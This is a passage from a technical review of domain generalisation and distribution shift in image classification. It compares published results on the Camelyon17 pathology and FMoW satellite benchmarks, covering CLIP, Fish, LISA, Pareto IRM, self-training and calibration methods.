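$$\theta = 0.6\,\theta_{\text{original}} + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

They chose these proportions so that the model would be about as accurate on early images as older networks pretrained on everyday photographs. A difference in accuracy on the late images would then not be due just to the model being better overall.

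| Model | Accuracy, early images | Accuracy, late images | Accuracy, late African images | Loss, late African images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | 61% | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet-121, ERM | 61% | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet-121, IRM | 59% | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

CLIP beat the DenseNet trained with ERM by 3 points on all late images and by 5 points in Africa. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with less accurate models, two other CLIP mixtures lost 2 and 3 points of average accuracy between the early and late periods, while a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 with similar early accuracy lost 8 and 6. CLIP's smaller losses support the idea that its broad pretraining makes it less sensitive to changes over time.

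CLIP's pretraining may also have given it an advantage that the split was meant to rule out. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, so its web training images, unlike the DenseNet's training data, may show places as they looked in the late period, after 2013. Such overlap would help someone who wants to map land use, but it would make the benchmark a weaker test of how CLIP would perform on changes after its own pretraining.

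The last column of the table is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A model that gave all 62 classes equal probability would have a loss of ln 62, or 4.13, on every image. The DenseNet trained with ERM classified a third of the late African images correctly, but its average loss on them was 5.41, worse than equal probabilities would give, because it gave very high probabilities to many of its wrong answers.

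CLIP's loss in Africa was much lower, but this comparison is less reliable than the one for accuracy. Li and colleagues rescaled CLIP's probabilities so that its loss on the early images matched that of the older networks, which raised it from 1.6 to 2.78. If the rescaling pulled the probabilities closer together, it also limited the probability CLIP could assign to a wrong answer.

Other ways of fine-tuning CLIP have done somewhat better. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) keeps CLIP's original objective of matching images to text instead of training a separate classifier. It reached 41.3% on the late images, against 40.4% for a method that first fits a linear probe and then trains the whole network. These are almost certainly worst-region scores rather than averages, since a DenseNet already averages 53%.

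*Model soups* (2022) fine-tunes a larger CLIP model many times with different settings and averages the resulting weights, which also improved accuracy on FMoW. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small added module that adapts to a few unlabelled images from the new domain. With a smaller CLIP model, its worst-region accuracy was 3.1 points higher than that of an earlier method of the same kind, but with a larger model the gain was only 0.3 points.

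### Scores from other splits

Many papers report results on "FMoW" that cannot be compared with results on the official test. For example, *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes a dataset it calls WILDS-FMoW, with over 340,000 training images from 45 countries and about 72,000 test images from 17 other countries. The official split has 76,863 training images and does not require training and test images to come from different countries.

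Neither *SatMAE* (2022) nor *DINOv3* (2025) shows how well a foundation model for satellite images would do on later images from Africa after training only on images from before 2013. *SatMAE* uses the original FMoW collection and a new version with Sentinel-2 images of the same locations. *DINOv3* compares a model pretrained on satellite images with one pretrained on web images, using other collections such as GEO-Bench, and finds the web model very competitive.

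### Average gains and gains in Africa

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, used the official split and its scoring rules. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each year on a common set of features. It then compares the overall style of the unlabelled late images with the style of each training year, and gives more weight to the classifiers from the most similar years:

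$$w_e = \frac{\exp(-d_e/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

Here d_e is the distance in style between year e and the late images, and the sum runs over the most similar years. A small τ puts most of the weight on the closest of these years.

With a ResNet-50, average accuracy rose from 46.7% for ERM to 50.2% for LADDER, a gain of 3.5 points. Worst-region accuracy rose only from 30.7% to 31.5%, a gain of 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.9. Jiang and colleagues also report the unweighted average over the continents, which rose from 45.5% to 49.1%. If the same continent was the worst throughout, the other four gained 4.3 points on average, more than five times the worst continent's gain.

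LADDER computes one set of weights for all the late images, so images from Africa and Europe get the same mixture of classifiers. Matching styles also contributed little. With the same weight for every year, accuracy was 49.7% on average and 30.5% in the worst region. None of the five other specialised methods compared had higher worst-region accuracy than ERM.

| Model | Average accuracy, late images | Worst-region accuracy | Difference in points |
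|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ERM (Koh and colleagues) | 53.0% | 32.3% | 20.7 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT (Li and colleagues) | 56% | 38% | 18 |
| ResNet-50, ERM (Jiang and colleagues) | 46.7% | 30.7% | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50, LADDER (Jiang and colleagues) | 50.2% | 31.5% | 18.7 |
| DenseNet-121 with late training images (Koh and colleagues) | 57.4% | 48.6% | 8.8 |

Methods that raise average accuracy have therefore not reliably improved accuracy on the worst continent. CLIP raised both scores and slightly reduced the difference between them, while LADDER raised the average and increased the difference. Because only one image in nine comes from Africa, a method can raise the average by several points without any improvement there. A smaller difference also doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy in Africa. Among the models trained only on early images, the ResNet-50 trained with ERM has the smallest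 difference because it is less accurate on the other continents.

The 2026 scores are also lower than those of the 2021 DenseNet. They come from a ResNet-50, a small network by current standards, so they are evidence about LADDER but not about how well the largest current models could do in Africa. The DenseNet trained with late images has by far the highest worst-region accuracy in the table, at 48.6%. The same kind of DenseNet scored 32.3% without those images, and *Finetune like you pretrain* reached 41.3% with CLIP.

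## Specialised training methods compared with ordinary training

Group DRO, IRM and CORAL did no better than ordinary training (ERM) on Camelyon17 and FMoW in 2021. Of the many methods proposed since then, several have higher published scores on both datasets. But ERM with careful tuning and standard image augmentation does about as well as these methods on FMoW and better on Camelyon17, without using any information about domains. The clearest gains over tuned ERM come from methods that also train on unlabelled images from the test hospital or, for FMoW, the later years.

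### Equal tuning in DomainBed

A new method can seem to beat ERM only because its developers tuned it more carefully or gave it a larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test collection called DomainBed to remove such differences. Its seven datasets include recoloured or rotated digits, photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object, and wildlife-camera pictures from different locations. They gave ERM and eight specialised methods the same networks and augmentation, and tried 20 random choices of settings per method for every held-out domain. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

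Ordinary training (ERM) averaged 67.0% on the held-out domains. The best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, while IRM averaged 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on all four datasets where the two were compared, probably in part because much of the earlier work used smaller networks.

These averages depend on how the developer chooses the settings. The developer can pick the settings that do best on held-out images from the training domains, or those that do best when each training domain is held out in turn. A third option is to use labelled images from the test domain, but a developer has none from a truly new site. ERM averaged 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% under these three rules, a wider range than the spread across methods under the first rule.

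In the recoloured digits, colour correlates positively with the label in two of the three domains and negatively in the third. IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when settings were chosen on test images, but 51.8% and 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains. IRM could therefore find a much better network, but the training domains gave no way to identify it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

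None of the seven datasets contains pathology or satellite images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

### Fish: training steps that help every domain

The gradient of the loss records how much a small change in each of a network's weights would change the loss, and training moves the weights a little way against it. Let G_A and G_B be the gradients for images from hospitals A and B. A training step of size α on images from A changes the loss at B to approximately

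$$L_B(\theta - \alpha G_A) \approx L_B(\theta) - \alpha \, G_A \cdot G_B.$$

If the product of the gradients, G_A · G_B, is positive, learning from A also helps at B. If it is negative, learning from A makes the network worse at B. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* therefore proposes rewarding large products between the gradients of different domains, as well as lowering the average loss.

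Optimising the products directly would require second derivatives, which are slow to compute for a large network. Fish approximates them in three steps.

1. It makes a copy of the network.
2. It trains the copy on a small batch of images from one domain, then on a batch from the next, each time starting from where the last step ended.
3. It moves the original weights part of the way towards those of the copy.

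With two domains, the copy's weights end up, on average, at a distance from the original of

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{\theta} - \theta] \approx -\alpha\,(G_A + G_B) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla\,(G_A \cdot G_B).$$

The first term lowers the loss in both domains, as ERM would. The second term raises the product of the two domains' gradients, and it arises because the copy has already been trained on one domain when it computes its gradient for the other.

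In a small artificial example, one feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy everywhere, while others do better in the training domains and fail in the test domain. ERM scored 97% in the training domains and 57% in the test domain, and Fish scored 93% in both.

It is less clear that Fish works this way on real images. *Gradient Matching* reported that the gradient inner products rose during training on artificial coloured shapes. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) tracked the angles between the domains' gradients on two DomainBed datasets and found that the gradients agreed less under Fish than under ERM.

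A control experiment on FMoW also raises doubts about how much Fish gains from domain information. Fish was trained on random batches instead of batches from single domains, which removed all information about year and continent. Worst-region accuracy was 34.3% with the real domains, 33.4% with random batches and 31.7% for ERM. About two-thirds of the gain over ERM remained without the domains, although these differences are uncertain with three runs each. On DomainBed, Fish averaged 67.1%, against 67.0% for ERM.

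### LISA: mixing images of the same class

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, change the training images instead of adding a penalty. Their method, LISA, blends two images and their labels in random proportions:

$$x = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda)x_j, \qquad y = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda)y_j$$

LISA chooses the pairs in one of two ways. It can blend images of the same class from different domains, such as a darkly stained tumour patch from one hospital and a pale one from another. The result still shows tumour, but its stain matches neither hospital's. It can also blend images of different classes from the same domain. If λ is 0.7, the label becomes 70% tumour and 30% normal, and a network cannot predict those proportions from the hospital's stain.

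For Camelyon17 and FMoW, Yao and colleagues blended only images of the same class, and picked the pairs without regard to domain because this gave the best results. They suggest that domain and label are only weakly associated in these datasets, so there is little spurious correlation to remove. On both benchmarks, LISA is therefore a form of data augmentation that does not use information about hospitals, years or continents.

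Further controls suggest that most of LISA's gain on Camelyon17 does not depend on mixing images from different hospitals. Blending patches of the same class from the same hospital raised accuracy from 70.3% to 75.5%, compared with 77.1% for LISA. On FMoW, the same restriction gave 32.2%, no better than ERM, while LISA reached 35.5%, so mixing across years and continents seems to matter there.

Yao and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could identify the hospital from a network's outputs on Camelyon17. Its accuracy was 49.4% for ERM and slightly lower, at 45.2%, for LISA. It rose to 61.4% for V-REx, even though that method is designed to make networks treat hospitals alike by penalising differences in loss between them.

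### Pareto IRM: several penalties at once

The practical version of IRM is much weaker than the original condition, because it checks only whether multiplying all of a network's outputs by one number would lower the loss in some domain. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two signs that predict a label. One is right 90% of the time in both training domains, while the other is right 89% of the time in one domain and 60% in the other. IRM should rely only on the stable sign, but some rules that combine both signs also pass the weaker check. One of these rules has a lower training loss than the stable sign alone, so the practical version selects it.

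Chen, Zhou and colleagues add the V-REx penalty, the variance of the loss between domains, and prove that this excludes the wrong rules in a family of such examples. The network then has three quantities to minimise:

$$\min_f \; \big( L_{\text{ERM}},\; L_{\text{IRM}},\; \operatorname{Var}_d(L_d) \big)$$

A solution is *Pareto optimal* if none of the three terms (the average loss and the two penalties) can fall without another rising. The usual approach adds the terms with fixed weights, which need a lot of tuning and cannot reach every Pareto optimal solution. Pareto IRM first trains with ERM alone, then adjusts the weights at every step to steer the network towards a chosen balance that gives the two penalties far higher priority than the average loss. On a version of the recoloured digits where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, Pareto IRM scored 69.2%, against a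 best possible score of 75%. ERM scored 17.1%, well below guessing.

The first stage of ERM training may limit what the penalties can achieve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analysed a two-layer network on simplified data in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They proved that ERM learns both stable and misleading features, and learns the misleading ones faster if they predict the label better in training. The IRM penalty alone did not make the network learn new features, so it cannot supply a useful sign of disease that ERM has barely learned.

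The proposed remedy, FeAT, repeatedly separates the training images that the network gets right from those it gets wrong, then trains on both sets so that the network learns new features from its errors without losing the old ones. The proof covers only a very simple network, but the starting point also affects Fish, which did best on Camelyon17 when it started from a partly trained ERM network and best on FMoW when it started from a fully trained one.

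### Published scores on Camelyon17 and FMoW

The table gives percent accuracy at the Camelyon17 test hospital and in the worst region of FMoW's late images, with standard deviations across runs in parentheses. Each method had ten runs on Camelyon17 and three on FMoW.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2021 baseline | 70.3 (6.4) | 32.3 (1.25) |
| V-REx | 71.5 (8.3) | 27.2 (0.78) |
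| Fish | 74.7 (7.1) | 34.6 (0.18) |
| Pareto IRM | 74.0 (7.0) | 35.5 (1.13) |
| The same penalties with fixed weights | 67.0 (6.6) | 33.7 (0.78) |
| LISA, in Yao and colleagues | 77.1 (6.5) | 35.5 (0.65) |
| LISA, in Chen, Zhou and colleagues | 74.7 (6.1) | 33.5 (0.70) |
| ERM with augmentation, WILDS 2.0 | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) |

On Camelyon17, Fish leads the 2021 baseline by 4.4 points and Pareto IRM by 3.7, each with a standard error of about 3, so these leads could be due to the choice of random seeds. LISA leads by 6.8 points in the paper that introduced it, more than twice the standard error, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues report a lower score for LISA, which reduces the lead to 4.4. On FMoW, Fish, LISA and Pareto IRM lead by 2.3 to 3.2 points in the papers that introduced them. These leads are three to four times their standard errors, though three runs give only a rough estimate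 of the variation.

The last row is stronger evidence against the specialised methods. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, the WILDS researchers retuned ERM and trained it on images with randomly changed colours and shapes and with parts blanked out. On Camelyon17, this augmentation raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than any specialised method in the table had made. On FMoW, it raised worst-region accuracy only from 33.7% to 34.8%, but that is above Fish, and its difference from LISA and Pareto IRM is within the noise.

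The comparison is not quite fair, because Fish and Pareto IRM might also improve with the same augmentation. The baseline for them would then be 82.0% instead of 70.3%. Much of the gain on Camelyon17 probably comes from the colour changes, which imitate differences in staining. These changes are cruder than the stain augmentation of Gao and colleagues, which reached about 90%.

Validation accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing between methods. The appendix of *Gradient Matching* gives results on an earlier version of Camelyon17, where CORAL scored higher than Fish at the validation hospital (86.3% against 82.5%) but much lower at the test hospital (59.2% against 79.5%).

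Chen, Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing networks by their penalties as well as their validation accuracy. When they tried this with four specialised methods on wildlife photographs, accuracy at the worst camera location rose by 0 to 3.1 points. This does not solve the problem for Camelyon17, where CORAL's penalty favoured networks that failed at the test hospital.

### Unlabelled images from the new site

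A hospital that cannot label its slides can usually still supply them unlabelled. WILDS 2.0, the 2021 update of the collection, added 600,030 unlabelled patches from the Camelyon17 test hospital and 173,208 unlabelled satellite images from FMoW's test years, none of which appear in the test sets. The researchers compared ERM with six methods that use such images, and tuned every method by random search with the same augmentation.

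CORAL and DANN train a network to produce similar features for labelled and unlabelled images. Three other methods use *self-training*, in which a network labels the unlabelled images and then trains on those labels.

- Pseudo-Label updates these answers continually during training.
- FixMatch also does so, but it takes the answer from a lightly altered image and trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily altered version.
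- Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" network on the labelled images until it stops improving. The teacher labels the new images, and a "student" network trains on both sets with heavy augmentation. The student can then become the next teacher.

SwAV, the sixth method, is *self-supervised*, meaning it starts without class labels. It makes several altered versions of each image, sorts their features into clusters, and trains the network to put versions of the same image in the same cluster. The network then learns to recognise tumours or land use from the labelled training images.

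| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with augmentation | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) |
| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | 34.1 (0.6) |
| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | 34.6 (1.7) |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 (8.2) | 33.7 (0.2) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) |
| SwAV | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) |

Only Noisy Student and SwAV beat ERM, and they did so on both datasets. On Camelyon17, SwAV did almost as well on images from a new hospital as on images from the training hospitals, where it scored 92.3%. Both methods also cut the spread between seeds from 7.4 points to about 2. Augmentation alone had raised ERM's average without reducing that spread.

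Noisy Student and FixMatch both train a network on its own predicted labels for altered images, but FixMatch scores almost 16 points lower on Camelyon17. The WILDS researchers suspect that FixMatch does worse because it updates these labels with every batch from the start of training. The network makes many mistakes at that stage, and training on them can entrench them. This would be a particular danger on Camelyon17, because networks tend to miss tumours at new hospitals, and training on tumour patches wrongly labelled "normal" would teach the network to miss more.

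The poor results of CORAL and DANN fit Arjovsky and colleagues' objection that matching features across domains can fail when the proportions of the classes differ. The unlabelled patches may well include a smaller share of tumour patches than the training set, which is balanced.

On FMoW, even the best of these methods improved accuracy much less than labels did. Training ERM with the true labels of the additional images raised worst-region accuracy by 23.9 points, to 58.7%. Without those labels, Noisy Student gained 3.0 points over ERM, about an eighth as much.

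Camelyon17 and FMoW were also the only two of the eight datasets in WILDS 2.0 on which any method clearly beat ERM. The other six include wildlife photographs, molecules and product reviews. Faulty implementations probably don't explain the failures, because all the methods except CORAL beat ERM on DomainNet, an older benchmark, in a shift from photographs to sketches. The successful methods rely on alterations that change an image but not its class, and nobody has equally good ones for text or molecules. For the wildlife photographs, the unlabelled images came from different cameras than the test images, so the network could not learn about the test locations from them.

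### Failed methods or too few hospitals?

Fish, IRM and Group DRO all try to learn rules that hold across domains, and these results can be read as a failure of that approach. Newer comparisons are no more encouraging. In Jiang and colleagues' 2026 tests on a small network, neither LADDER nor five older specialised methods clearly beat ERM on FMoW's worst continent. In *HypCBC*, also from 2026, ERM reached 94.0% on Camelyon17, so other methods could gain at most six points.

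The other reading is that Camelyon17 cannot test the approach, because it has only three training hospitals. Suppose that a single number, such as darkness, could describe a hospital's stain, and that researchers picked hospitals at random. A new hospital would then be equally likely to take any rank among the n training hospitals and itself, so the chance that its stain is darker or paler than all of theirs is

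$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

If hospitals are drawn at random, a new one has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of three training hospitals on any given characteristic, and it takes 39 training hospitals to reduce that chance to 5%. Real hospitals differ in many ways, so a new one is more likely to be unusual in at least one of them. Koh and colleagues also deliberately chose an unusual hospital for the test. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), which aims for good performance in most domains that a model is likely to meet, argues that comparisons of worst-domain performance on DomainBed are meaningless because each dataset has only four or six domains.

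The paper that introduced Fish tests how the number of training domains affects accuracy. Networks learned to distinguish squares from ovals. Each training domain had a different pair of colours for the two shapes, and the test assigned colours at random. With ten training domains, Fish was more than 90% accurate. ERM remained close to guessing until there were 20 domains, and reached 95% only with 40 or more. If hospitals behaved like these coloured shapes, a method like Fish would have its largest advantage with roughly ten to twenty hospitals, and ERM would catch up with enough of them.

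A shortage of domains cannot explain all the failures. Fish gained little on FMoW, which has 55 training domains from eleven years and five continents, although neighbouring years resemble each other, so these domains vary less than 55 separate sources would. On the WILDS wildlife photographs, which have over 200 training cameras, ERM scored 30.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, Pareto IRM 27.9, Fish 24.8 and IRM 15.1. Only CORAL did better than ERM, with 32.7. The developers of Fish acknowledge that it struggles to beat ERM when there are very many domains. Chen, Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that practical IRM can choose the wrong rule even with infinitely many domains and images.

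The type of shift probably matters as much as the number of domains. In CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of online comments, mentions of some demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic" in the training data, and the same groups appear in the test set. Accuracy in the worst group was 56.0% for ERM, 70.0% for Group DRO and 75.2% for Pareto IRM. Giving both classes equal weight explains part of the gain, since it raised ERM to 66.6% in WILDS 2.0, but the specialised methods keep a clear advantage. Camelyon17 has balanced classes and no such correlation for these methods to remove. The difficulty there is an unfamiliar stain, and training on varied colours or on images from the new hospital addresses that more directly than a penalty computed on the three training hospitals.

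Researchers could test whether Fish and Pareto IRM need more training hospitals or unbalanced classes to outperform a well-tuned ERM. They could increase the number of training hospitals from three to thirty, once with balanced classes and once with a diagnosis that is more common at some hospitals than at others. If either method overtook ERM as hospitals were added in both cases, three hospitals were too few. If it did so only with unbalanced classes, the method was not designed for the balanced classes in Camelyon17.

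## Predicting accuracy at a new site before deployment

A hospital choosing a classifier must judge whether it will work on local images, usually before anyone has labelled many of them. Developers always know a model's score on held-out images from its training domains. On FMoW, this score predicts accuracy on later images very well, but on Camelyon17 it predicts accuracy at a new hospital poorly.

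### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each dataset, the researchers trained many models on the same source data. They tested each model on new images from that source and from a shifted one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

They stretched both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2, so small differences near 100% take up more room. On these axes the points often fall close to a straight line:

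$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) \approx a \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on source data}) + b$$

On FMoW, a line fitted to 162 models accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on the late images. Changing the network design, training longer, using more training images or starting from a network pretrained on everyday photographs moved a model only along the line.

The model with the best score on early satellite images will probably also do best on later ones, which makes it easier to choose a model. A new method makes a model more robust, and not just better overall, only if it lifts the model above the line. The CLIP model that Li and colleagues tested seems to be above it, since it matched a DenseNet on early images and beat it by 3 points on late ones.

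However, a very high correlation is easier to get when the models range from very poor to very good. If late accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points across the models, predictions from the line would still be off by about 1.3 points, which is as large as the difference between many published methods. Fitting the line also requires labelled images from the shifted source, so a developer cannot use it to predict accuracy at a site that has none.

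Camelyon17 has no such line. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the test hospital. The spread stayed wide after the researchers averaged each type of model over ten runs, so random seeds do not fully explain it. Pretraining on everyday photographs did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation narrowed the spread considerably but did not remove it.

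*Accuracy on the Line* offers a simple theory of when a line appears. Images of two classes form two round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. If the space has many dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to the one a given model uses, so the push hardly matters. The result is a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a model that is 84% accurate on the source data falls to 76%, and one at 98% falls to 92%.

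The theory predicts no linear relationship between models' accuracies on the original and shifted data if the shift is not random with respect to the models. A new stain may be such a shift, because it changes the colour of every patch in a similar way and networks differ in how much they rely on colour. The small number of slides may also add to the scatter. In a test on everyday photographs, replacing varied test images with many altered copies of a few originals made the accuracies on shifted data much more scattered. The Camelyon17 test patches resemble such copies because they come from only ten slides.

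### Models that differ only at the next hospital

Researchers call a task *underspecified* if many different models fit the training data and the validation data equally well. An invented example shows how such models can part ways at a new hospital. Suppose a network can use two signs of tumour, the shape of the nuclei (x₁) and their darkness (x₂). At the training hospitals both signs are +1 in every tumour patch and −1 in every normal one. The network computes

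$$s = w\,x_1 + (1 - w)\,x_2$$

with a weight w between 0 and 1, and reports a tumour if s is positive. Because the two signs always agree, s is the same for every w. No number of held-out patches from these hospitals can tell a network that relies on shape from one that relies on darkness, and the random seed may decide which of them training produces.

A new hospital uses a paler stain, which lowers x₂ by 2 in every patch. Tumour patches now score 2w − 1, which is positive only if w is above 0.5. Normal patches still score below zero for any w. Networks that rely mainly on shape are still 100% accurate, while those that rely mainly on darkness miss every tumour and are 50% accurate.

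### When a validation hospital helps

Developers can try to expose such differences by testing at a hospital that supplied no training data. In the example, this works if the validation hospital also has an unusual stain. If its stain matches that of the training hospitals, every network scores 100% there and developers learn nothing about w.

Choosing the network that scores best at a validation hospital can even reduce accuracy at the next one. Suppose some networks also use the fine texture of the tissue, and the validation hospital's scanner blurs it. Choosing by score there rules out the networks that depend on texture. The chosen network may depend entirely on darkness, in which case it will fail at the hospital with the pale stain. Good results at one new hospital are evidence about the next only if the two differ from the training hospitals in similar ways.

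CORAL's strong validation and weak test results in the 2021 baselines fit this account, and newer networks can show the same reversal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, trained three small vision transformers three ways: with the ordinary loss, with a loss that discourages overconfidence, and with their own method, FGR. For Swin-Tiny, ordinary training had the highest validation accuracy (94.2%) and the lowest test accuracy (82.7%). FGR scored 90.7% on validation and 91.5% on test, so choosing by validation accuracy would have lowered test accuracy by almost 9 points. The drop would have been about 2 points for the second network and zero for the third.

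A developer with labelled data from several hospitals can hold out each hospital in turn, which tests the model against more kinds of change than holding out only one. This cannot show how the model will perform with a stain or scanner that none of those hospitals uses.

### Does a strong correlation hide spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show a strong line because their test data lack the shifts that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses spurious features. A strong line may therefore not mean that whatever helps a model on familiar data also helps it elsewhere.

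In the earlier example of two hospitals, the model that recognises only the hospital beats the one that uses the real sign of disease on held-out images from A and B but does much worse at Hospital C, so plotting accuracy at C against accuracy at A and B gives no upward line. If 80% of the images at C showed disease instead of 30%, the hospital-recogniser would score 80% there and beat the other model again. A benchmark built on that version of C would rank ordinary training best and would never show that the resulting model ignores the tissue.

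Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features. They prove that under these conditions, models' accuracy before the shift cannot have a strong positive correlation with their accuracy after it. They found such a correlation in most of the leading benchmarks they audited. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly notes that FMoW's test images do not reverse the misleading correlations in its training data. Ordinary training matches specialised methods on FMoW, but for this reason the result is only weak evidence against methods designed to remove spurious features.

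A benchmark such as Camelyon17, where accuracy at the original sites and accuracy at new sites do not fall on a line, is not necessarily a good test of spurious features. Unfamiliar stains and a shortage of slides can also scatter the points, and in Camelyon17 the hospital does not predict the label. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative.

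An average over a whole test set can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. Such a search will nearly always find a few images, but some of the groups made up more than half of the test set, and their images shared recognisable features. A developer who chooses a model for its higher source accuracy could therefore get one that is better on average but worse on a large, identifiable part of the data.

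One can object that benchmarks should contain the shifts that users meet, so a benchmark without reversed correlations is realistic if correlations seldom reverse in practice. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen's reply that some critical situations do require models to resist spurious correlations. It is also unclear how much the specialised methods would gain from better benchmarks. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial correlation to patient data and reversed it in the test data. When the correlation was extreme, the specialised methods beat ordinary training, which did worse than chance, but they remained far below a model trained without the artificial correlation.

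### Estimates without labels

A hospital with unlabelled images can run two classifiers on them and count how often they disagree. With two classes, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so

$$\text{average error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{they disagree}) + P(\text{both are wrong}).$$

The hospital can measure how often two networks disagree, but not how often both are wrong. If they disagree on 10% of patches, their average error is at least 5%. If they also miss the same tumours in another 25% of patches, their average error is 30%. A developer who assumed that their errors were independent would estimate an accuracy of about 95% instead of the true 70%.

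If two networks often disagree at a new site, that is a reliable warning that at least one is inaccurate there, but agreement is only weak reassurance because both can make the same mistake. On Camelyon17, for example, networks tend to miss tumours at new hospitals. Two networks with different designs and training data should share fewer mistakes, but a pale stain may mislead both.

Other methods use measurements from a single model. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for such predictions, cites methods based on the size of the network's gradients and on how clearly its features separate into groups. The simplest method is to average the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. A well-calibrated model with an average confidence of 80% is right 80% of the time.

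Under distribution shift, a model's average confidence can be far from its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that a DenseNet with ordinary training was 52.3% accurate on the shifted FMoW images, with an expected calibration error of 41.9 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, the network's average confidence was about 94%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 5.7 points. On Camelyon17, the network was 86.8% accurate, and scaling reduced its calibration error from 12.2 to 6.2 points.

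### Calibration under shift

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models to find out which calibration methods still work under a shift. Their eight tasks include Camelyon17, chest X-rays, mammograms and wildlife photographs. They compared five training losses and ten ways of adjusting the predicted probabilities after training, on networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned foundation models.

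The most effective adjustment for a single model was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used to fit the temperature. Developers normally use only held-out images from the training domains, and Roschewitz and colleagues added about a tenth as many textures. This improved calibration on shifted data on all eight tasks and worked at least as well as a method designed for shifts. A likely reason is that the textures belong to none of the classes, so the fit favours a temperature that lowers the model's confidence.

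The drawback of the extra caution is that on several tasks, including Camelyon17, models that were better calibrated on shifted data were worse calibrated on familiar data. A hospital that resembles the training hospitals might therefore do better with the ordinary temperature.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, whichever adjustment the researchers used. Averaging the predictions of three models also improved calibration. Fitting an ordinary temperature to each model before averaging worked best for these ensembles under shift. With this procedure, adding the textures often worsened calibration, including on Camelyon17. An ensemble of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

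Temperature scaling never changes which class a model predicts, so it cannot recover a missed tumour. With two classes, it moves all probabilities towards 50% or all of them away from it. If a new stain lowers the tumour score of every patch, the remedy is to add a constant to the scores, which temperature scaling cannot do. This may help explain why Koyun found that a temperature fitted at the source hospital sometimes made calibration worse at the target.

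### A small labelled sample combined with predictions

A small labelled sample from the new site can reveal a large drop in accuracy. In the September 2026 study by Vadlamani and colleagues, the DenseNet's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen Camelyon17 hospitals. With 100 labelled patches drawn at random, an estimate of accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a drop of 18 or 29 points, but not to choose between two similar models.

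The patches should come from many slides. If ten slides supply ten patches each, and patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.1 in whether the model is right, the standard error rises to 6.3 points.

*Prediction-powered inference* gets more out of the same labels by combining them with a model's predictions on a large unlabelled set. To estimate the average of some quantity Y, such as the share of patches with tumour, it computes

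$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j)}_{\text{average prediction, unlabelled}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)}_{\text{average error, labelled}}.$$

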